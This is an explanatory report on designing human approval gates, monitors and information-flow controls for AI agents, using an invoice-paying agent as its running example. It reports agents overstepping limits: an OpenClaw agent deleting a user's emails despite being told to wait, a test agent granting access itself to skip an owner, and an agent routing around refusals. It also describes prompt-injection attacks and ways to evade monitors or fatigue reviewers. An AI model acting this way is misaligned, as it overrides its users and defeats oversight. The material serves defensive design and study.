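A step should wait for approval if nobody can undo it, if it sends money or private data out of the company, if it changes permissions, or if it affects many people at once. Changing permissions may do no damage by itself, but it allows later steps the company would otherwise have blocked. The number of people matters because emailing the wrong payment date to one supplier can be fixed with an apology, but sending the same email to 400 suppliers could take the finance office days to sort out.

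The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has a similar list and adds two cases. One is unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't need. The other is any action that exceeds a limit users have set for themselves, such as a purchase above a certain amount.

The size of a payment can be a poor guide to its importance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Even inexpensive new commitments therefore belong on the list of steps that need approval.

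OpenAI also suggests working out the most serious outcome an agent can cause before someone else has to decide. This is a good way to check whether approvals are in the right places. If an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, approval before sending limits what goes out by email, but the agent has already read the records. They could still leak another way, as data did through an image address in the EchoLeak attack.

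A running total can also trigger approval, as it does in European payment rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) normally requires payment providers to verify a customer with at least two separate proofs, but it lets them skip this for online payments of up to €30. The exemption ends once earlier payments since the last check total more than €100 or, if the provider counts payments instead, once there have been more than five. The company could likewise let the invoice agent pay small bills without approval until the day's total reached $5,000, then require approval for the rest.

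### Run, ask or never

Suppose the invoice agent has its $2,000 ceiling and the payment service also checks the user's permissions. The company can then sort the agent's actions like this:

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail and invoices | Run | Changes nothing |
| Pay up to $2,000 to a supplier's recorded account, with a matching purchase order | Run, up to $5,000 a day, then ask | Outsiders can't edit the records that support the payment |
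| Pay up to $2,000 to a recorded account, with no purchase order | Ask | The invoice is the only evidence that the company owes the money |
| Reply to a supplier | Ask | Nobody can take back a leak or a promise |
| Renew a contract | Ask | Commits the company to something new |
| Pay an account that isn't in the supplier records | Never | The approver can't tell from a prompt whose account it is |
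| Pay more than $2,000 | Never | Exceeds the agent's ceiling |
| Read staff pay records, or change anyone's permissions | Never | The job doesn't require it |

Refusing payments to new accounts is safer than putting them under "ask", as some companies would. The manager would see only a supplier's name and an unfamiliar number, and the way to check the number is to phone the supplier. A person can make that call and update the supplier records by hand, after which the agent can pay the new account as usual. The European rules treat payees similarly: changing a list of trusted payees requires the full identity check, but paying someone on the list may not. With this setting, the white-text attack leads to a refusal instead of a prompt that a busy manager might approve.

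The table also needs a default for actions that aren't in it. IMDA recommends refusing them until the organisation has an approval policy for them.

An approval that covers future actions moves them from "ask" to "run". IMDA describes how this works in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The agent can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A command that looks suspicious, such as a routine download that also writes to an unexpected file, needs new approval even if the user has already allowed similar ones. Lasting approvals reduce the number of prompts, but a company using an agent should review permanent ones as it would any other permission. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends limiting every approval in time and scope.

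### Meta's Rule of Two

The table deals with actions one at a time, but the danger often comes from combining them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this with a rule for whole sessions. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance) or communicate externally.

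Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" limits an agent to two of three capabilities in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three in one session should not work on its own. Meta requires supervision at a minimum, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

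Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to collect private mail and forward it to an attacker. The developer can prevent the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient.

The invoice agent has all three properties because it reads mail from anyone, has access to the company's accounts, and can pay bills and send replies. The company can't remove the first without making the agent useless, but it can supervise the third, as shown in the table for replies and unsupported bills. Checking a bill against a purchase order could count as another means of validation, though Meta doesn't define how reliable that validation has to be.

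The rule extends the "lethal trifecta", a warning by the software developer Simon Willison that an agent with private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate externally is vulnerable to data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of changing state to this list, since a hijacked agent can do worse things than leak data. He saw support for the rule in a study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, which found that attackers bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. If such defences are that unreliable, limiting which capabilities an agent can combine is probably safer than relying on them.

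Willison soon updated *New prompt injection papers* to point out a problem with Meta's diagram. It marked A and C together as safe, but an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without any private data. For instance, it could post a stranger's insults under the company's name. Meta could reply that B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so many dangerous changes already involve all three properties, but the rule then depends on what a company considers sensitive.

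The rule also doesn't cover harm without an attacker. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change live systems but reads only text from trusted authors. It has only B and C, so the rule would let it work without approval. The rule wouldn't stop it from deleting a database by mistake, as the PocketOS agent did. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may confirm a warning blindly.

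Meta doesn't specify whether saving notes for later sessions counts as changing state. If it doesn't, an agent could copy an attacker's instruction into its notes during a session without access to private data, then read it in a later session that has such access. The company should treat saved notes as untrusted input, as in the source list.

The Rule of Two is most useful for finding agents that shouldn't run unsupervised. The company still needs the tests for high-impact steps to decide which of those agents' actions a person should review, and to catch dangerous steps by agents that satisfy the rule.

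### Why "confirm before acting" isn't enforcement

Software outside the model has to enforce the "ask" setting, just as it does the $2,000 ceiling. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, learned this in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, the agent program in the gym case, on her email.

Yue, Meta's safety director, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She ordered it to stop in messages that she later shared as screenshots, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about the incident.

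The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent's software compressed the earlier conversation to make room, a process called compaction. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during the compaction, and called the episode a "rookie mistake".

This account relies on Yue's own posts, and she wasn't sure of every detail. She thought she might have missed one of the instructions to "be proactive" when she tried to remove them all from the agent's files. Reports also differ on how much the agent deleted. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, as saying that it deleted the entire inbox.

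Whichever instruction was at fault, the agent was able to delete mail, and the only safeguard was text in the model's input instructing it to wait. Its later messages included an apology and a statement that it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval first. That rule is also text, so it could fail in the same way.

Yue could have given the agent permission to read mail but not delete it, or run it behind software that held each deletion until she approved it. The company also needs a way to stop the agent from outside the chat. OpenAI points out that stopping a program and revoking its access are separate operations, because a token may still work after the task ends.

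### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the manager is going through the mail and the agent opens a $1,900 bill from a supplier on file, with no matching purchase order. An enforced approval could work like this:

1. The model produces a payment request. The gateway between the agent and its tools finds that this action is set to "ask" and holds the request. The model doesn't get to decide whether to ask.
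2. The gateway creates an approval prompt from the held request and the supplier records, not from the model's summary.
3. The manager approves or denies it in a way the agent can't imitate.
4. The gateway records what the manager saw, the answer and the time in a log that the agent can't edit.
5. If the manager approved, the gateway releases that payment and nothing else. The payment service accepts the approval once.
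6. If nothing has used the approval within ten minutes, it expires.

The prompt might look like this:

```
Pay $1,900.00
To:       Longtime Supplier Ltd, account on file ending 0417
For:      Invoice 2291
Warning:  No matching purchase order
Asked by: invoice-agent, working for the manager
Expires:  10:40
```

OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A request that reads "Allow invoice-agent to use Payments?" would give the manager nothing to check. IMDA recommends a short, clear request that includes the risk, because people struggle to understand long logs.

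The third step matters because an agent working in the manager's browser could click an "approve" button itself. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by a product developer who builds AI agents for companies, accepts an ordinary logged-in session for routine requests but recommends a biometric check or a passkey for riskier ones. A passkey is a login key, usually kept on a person's device, that they unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

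The European payment rules provide a model for the fifth step. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one cancels the resulting code. The rules also allow one code for a batch, tied to the total amount and the specified payees, so the manager could approve ten listed bills at once without giving general permission to pay bills. An approved action can still differ from the one that runs, so the payment service should compare the two immediately before it pays.

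Circumstances can change while a request waits, so Biometric Update recommends checking just before the action that the user is still eligible and the approver still has authority. If the connection fails after the payment service has accepted the request, the agent's software may send it again. The service should detect the repeat and return the original result instead of paying the supplier twice.

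*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds a read-back, which means checking the result after the action. For the invoice agent, the software would look up the completed payment and compare it with the approved one. This check can't undo a wrong payment, but it lets the company call the bank while a recall may still be possible.

Even an approved payment would still fail if it exceeded the $2,000 ceiling.

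### When the approver is away

If the manager isn't at the computer, the company can send the request to their phone through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out the procedure:

1. The agent's software contacts the authorization server directly, proves its own identity and names the person whose approval it needs.
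2. The server replies with an ID for the request and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example.
3. The server contacts the person on their own device, where they log in and make a decision.
4. If they agree, the agent's software gets an access token. It can check back repeatedly, wait for a notice that the token is ready, or have the server send the token directly. The request ID then stops working.

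CIBA doesn't guarantee a useful prompt. Its optional "binding message" is a short text, such as a code, that helps the person match the request on the phone to one on another screen. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, requires a readable statement of purpose in that field. The standard also allows additional fields, so the company could include the full payment details in the structured format that Lodderstedt and colleagues define.

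The token needs limits too. The standard's sample reply includes a refresh token, which the company shouldn't issue for a single approval.

A stranger or a faulty program could also trigger unwanted prompts. To guard against this, CIBA offers a secret code that the user must give the requesting software before it can send a prompt. But Fernandez and colleagues require the software to ask for the code each time and never store it, which doesn't work if the user is asleep during the nightly run. For that run, the company could limit how many prompts the agent can send.

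If nobody answers an approval request, the agent should not act. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. The invoice agent can leave the bill unpaid, report it and continue with the others. It shouldn't keep resending the request, since the manager could eventually approve it just to stop the prompts. If a late payment would be expensive, the company can name a backup approver in advance.

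Waiting for approval can also do harm, for example when someone is stealing data through a compromised account. The company should decide beforehand whether the agent may suspend the account without asking and, if so, give it permission for only that action. OpenAI recommends restricting automated incident response to pre-approved steps. Letting the agent proceed whenever nobody answers would be much riskier, because an attacker could wait until everyone was asleep.

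### Who should approve

The user who gave the agent its task usually knows best whether a step matches what they wanted. If a manager asked the agent to pay one bill and is then asked to approve paying another, they can recognise the mistake at once. But the user may not know how the step could affect other people, or may not have the authority to allow it.

In an example from Biometric Update, an employee named Emily asks an AI assistant for access to a dashboard of customer data. Emily confirms that the assistant has chosen the right dashboard, but the dashboard's owner decides whether she gets access. The article also describes a test agent that tried to skip the owner's decision. When a tester mentioned that the owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends giving the agent a connection that can only check access, so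 the application refuses any attempt to change it.

The same issue arises in the clerk's session, because the clerk can confirm that a bill is the one the agent should submit but can't approve the payment. The manager can approve the payment, which then has to run with a token that names the manager.

Asking the user to approve a step can catch an injected instruction or an agent's mistake if the user is honest, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest user, such as a manager who wants to pay an accomplice and will approve the payment. Where this risk is serious, a second person should also approve the step, like the second key that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The software also has to require everyone to get the second approval, which it did not do in the Financial Times account of the Kiro outage.

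The approver also needs to understand the request. IMDA warns that people who use agents to write code may lack the engineering knowledge to review it. A finance manager can judge an invoice but probably not a command that changes the payment database, so that request should go to a database engineer. For high-risk steps, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason before the person approves or rejects the request.

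## How well people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them

Two experiments in 2026 measured how often people reject harmful actions when an agent asks for approval. In both, people approved many of the harmful actions.

### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through one simulated day with no attacker involved. The assistant took 18 actions while sorting an inbox, arranging a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

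One group allowed or denied each action. For a second group, a model screened the actions first, let eight through and sent ten to the person. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

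In the second group, the model caught all the overreach and sent it to the participants. They had only ten prompts to answer, seven of them about overreach, but they blocked just 53.9% of it. The groups are too small to show that screening made people worse at blocking overreach, but it clearly didn't make them much better.

| Overreach | Approved when asked about every action | Approved after a model screened first | Approved under the person's own "ask" rule |
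|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
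| All except the airport call | 32.4% | 39.8% | 60.7% |

The call to the airport raises every total. It looks harmless, and most people would probably welcome it. If the call is left out, people who decided on every action approved about a third of the overreach.

Some of the other approvals may not have been mistakes either. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a user might still want $12 of insurance. Before the day began, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In the group with standing rules, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the person had said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them.

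### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

The group with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach, because 114 of its 140 rules (81%) were set to "ask". An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a person when the action comes up, and people approved most of these requests. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

The assigned task never required private data, so the stricter rule, "never", would have blocked two kinds of overreach without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't have known in advance that the task wouldn't need private data.

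Participants who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. This doesn't explain the group's low total, because the 40% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. People may have relaxed once they had set some rules, but Yan didn't test this.

Nineteen of the 35 people in this group joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan was recruiting for this group alone. Without them, the group's blocking rate was 25.0 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action, compared with 20.1 points lower in the full sample. The late recruits therefore don't explain the result, although the smaller sample leaves a wide margin of error. The difference from the group with a screening model is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

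Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a company can't judge its approval system by asking users whether they feel in control. The results also support using "never" for anything the job doesn't need, as the company did with staff pay records. If it had chosen "ask", protecting the records would have depended on someone refusing every request.

### What the prompt shows

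The decision may be easier with a better approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a case much like the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains an injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

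Eighty unpaid volunteers judged requests like this one, in four groups of 20 that each saw a different kind of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
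| The exact details as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the reviewer learned from the summary that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows, but not whether this would break the user's instruction.

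Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the summary itself is uncertain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the summary lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log.

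Better prompts also take longer to review. If the invoice agent asked for approval 30 times a day, the manager would spend about 8 minutes on short descriptions or 17 minutes on summaries. The manager might also refuse more genuine bills, which would leave real suppliers waiting. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

The company's prompt for the $1,900 bill shows the amount, the account and the missing purchase order. Judging by this experiment, it should also show what the manager originally asked the agent to do and which email the bill came from.

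### The monitor as an automatic gate

The summaries are meant to come from a monitor, a program that records every tool call and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's restriction, such as "totals only". Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without any people, letting it block an action if it found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide.

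The gate reduced harmful actions by an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. For an agent running on a second small model, they fell from 58 to 7. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

These results depend on a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, the first agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks, because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't trace. Attacks that were adapted to get past the monitor succeeded twice as often, in 12 of 120 runs. Like a task limit, the monitor needs a restriction that software can check.

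Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate decide clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

### Approval on real projects

Most of the evidence from everyday use concerns coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.

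Weak review by the user was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, at least some of the damage was permanent.

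These reports can't show how often approval works, because few people post publicly about a deletion they refused. They do show that many users stop reviewing altogether, which participants in the two experiments couldn't do.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a task due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything." People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than reported. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges, so some may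 still notice the requests that matter most.

Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. The invoice agent could get around a denied payment by splitting the bill, so the gateway should apply a denial to the whole invoice.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, though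 they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Habituation

People respond less and less to a signal that repeatedly turns out not to matter, which is called habituation. Answering many prompts is also tiring, and "approval fatigue" usually refers to both effects.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

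That is far below the 59.6% that participants blocked in Yan's experiment, or the 45% that volunteers refused with the plainest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. In those two studies, 39% and 50% of requests were harmful, and participants' only task was to judge them. Anthropic's testers were working on another task and saw one dangerous request among many safe ones, which is closer to ordinary work. The tasks and the people also differed, so the rarity of dangerous requests may not explain the entire gap. Fatigue doesn't explain it all either, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

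If reviewers tire, asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check every action, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so these percentages don't describe real people.

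Attackers can also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Someone targeting the invoice agent could send 40 small, plausible bills before the one that matters.

### Real stakes

People may be more careful in real life than in these experiments. In Yan's simulation, no real bank records were at risk, and a wrong click had no consequences. Participants also hadn't chosen the assistant's task, so they had to guess what they were supposed to want. A manager who knows the company's suppliers and will have to explain a missing $1,900 has more reason to look closely and a better chance of noticing something odd.

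Real users may also be less careful than study participants. Yan's session took about 11 minutes and the one by Hossain and colleagues about 20, while a manager may answer prompts every working day for years. Real users also face deadlines, can often turn prompts off, and may never encounter an attack. Since the studies could overstate or understate how often people catch harmful requests, a company shouldn't assume that its own staff will catch either 60% or 14% of them.

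A company can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers still catch them. If its agent pays invoices, the company could occasionally insert a fake bill that the payment service is set to reject.

### Asking less often

The simplest response to approval fatigue is to send people fewer requests. In comments to US officials cited in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should be sent to a person for approval.

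This saves time, but there is little evidence that it makes people better at catching harm. In Yan's experiment, screening cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 without improving the blocking rate. The standing rules cut it to 10.9, and that group had the lowest blocking rate. An 18-action day may be too short for fatigue to matter, so the benefit could be larger over months of use. But if even fresh reviewers refuse only 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's results suggest, preventing fatigue won't raise the rate much above that. Catching more would also require better prompts, or checks done by something other than a person.

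### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second model that decides whether the agent's next action may run. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, run without review. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or any text from outside, so neither can influence its decision. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check makes the final decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

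Error rates for automatic reviewers vary greatly from test to test:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Same |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
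| Auto mode, August 2026 | Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7%, down from 12% before changes | Not given |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | Not given |
| Monitor by Hossain and colleagues | 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions | 10.8% | 5.8% |

The 81% comes from an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the risky actions in that test were file edits inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. The requests were also deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is a better measure of auto mode's weak spots than of how it performs in ordinary use.

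Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An automatic reviewer for the invoice agent could make the same mistake if a user asked the agent to "settle the morning's bills".

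In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and people blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default, but the gap is so large that modest flaws in the study wouldn't reverse it. However, the testers were clicking through prompts while doing other work. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

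Two of Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker evidence. Among real sessions flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without any reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result.

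### Judging what a command does

Both people and automatic reviewers usually have to judge a command by its text. The command `make clean && make` may delete a few temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on instructions stored elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

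With Caper, 6.7% of tasks on a benchmark of risky coding work ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. When the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command called, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu, Chen and colleagues created the hidden-harm test. They also ran Claude Code's auto mode with a reviewing model other than the one Anthropic uses, so those results don't measure the product that customers use.

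A trial run works only if someone can reverse it. The invoice agent can't test a payment by sending it, but its software can check who owns the account and whether the company owes the money.

### Learning a user's choices

A system could also learn to answer permission prompts as the user would. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share for tasks such as booking a trip. They then trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people.

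The system was right 85.1% of the time. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of what they were willing to share. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

A system that perfectly predicts what a person would approve can still repeat that person's mistakes. When an assistant asked for data that a task didn't need but the participant believed was necessary, participants agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than a real preference. A system trained on the approvals of a manager who was too busy to read the requests could learn to approve everything.

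### Sandboxes and undo

Fewer actions need approval when an agent works in a sandbox. But when the sandbox blocks a legitimate command, the agent asks to run it outside, and users who get tired of these requests may turn the sandbox off. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes suited the work poorly in 41 of their 290 reports. The agent can also still delete files inside the sandbox.

Their alternative, YoloFS, lets an agent change files freely but keeps the changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of what changed and can restore an earlier state. The system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

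Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4, and the agent succeeded about as often as before. The projects in the 11 tasks had at most 41 lines of code, so a harmful change would be harder to spot in a real project.

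The company could apply the same idea to payments by holding the agent's approved bills until 4 p.m. The manager could then check one list against the day's orders and cancel anything suspicious before the money left the bank. One list would interrupt the manager less often than 30 separate prompts would, but a tired manager could approve the whole list without reading it.

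## Preventing harm from actions that are all permitted

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent email its outside auditor. A prompt injection could then get the agent to send raw invoice rows instead of totals, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The manager may read those rows, the agent's ceiling covers both reading invoices and writing to the auditor, and the mail service accepts the message, so all these limits allow the email. Each limit checks whether a call is permitted, but none records what went into the attachment.

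*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* examines where a check could catch a similar attack, in which an agent reads a calendar invitation and then tries to email someone outside the company. A check at the mail service can use only the valid token and the outside address, so it must refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A check closer to the agent can tell this message from legitimate outside mail only if software has recorded that the message drew on the invitation.

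An attacker may not need the agent to use an unexpected tool. Injected text may change only a detail, such as the recipient, as the white text in the invoice does. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this "within-tool" hijacking.

### Separating reading from acting

One remedy, proposed by Simon Willison in 2023, is to split the agent between two models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the tools but never reads outside text. A reader handles the outside text but has no tools. If a prompt injection hijacks the reader, the reader can return a wrong answer but can't make a payment.

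CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the plan into a computer program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that the planner writes this program using only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. For the $1,840 bill, a simplified version might look like this:

```python
invoice = read_invoice("2291")
amount  = reader("What is the total?", invoice)
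account = supplier_records("Longtime Supplier Ltd").account
pay(account, amount)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The white text reaches only the reader, after the planner has finished, so it can't add a line that emails staff pay records. A program can contain branches, such as "if the bill is overdue, pay it today", and an invoice can affect which branch runs but can't add a new one.

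A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. The white text could still make the reader return the wrong total. If the planner had taken the account number from the invoice, the program would pay the thief while still following the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) warns of this kind of damage. To guard against it, CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, including values calculated from other values, and can apply rules to them before each tool call.

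### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels every piece of data. One part of the label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label:

```
trust(x and y)    =  trusted only if x and y are both trusted
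readers(x and y)  =  readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Before a tool call, software compares the labels with the company's rules. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted text didn't influence the decision to take it. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. Rules can also differ by field, so a company can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

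The rule about readers stops the email to the auditor, because only finance staff may read the raw rows. But the totals come from those rows and inherit their label, so the rule would block them too. The company has to approve an exception, such as a fixed piece of code that adds up the rows and marks the result as readable by the auditor. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) calls an approved step like this a sanitizer. A language model would be a poor choice for this step, because a prompt injection could make it include the raw rows in the "totals".

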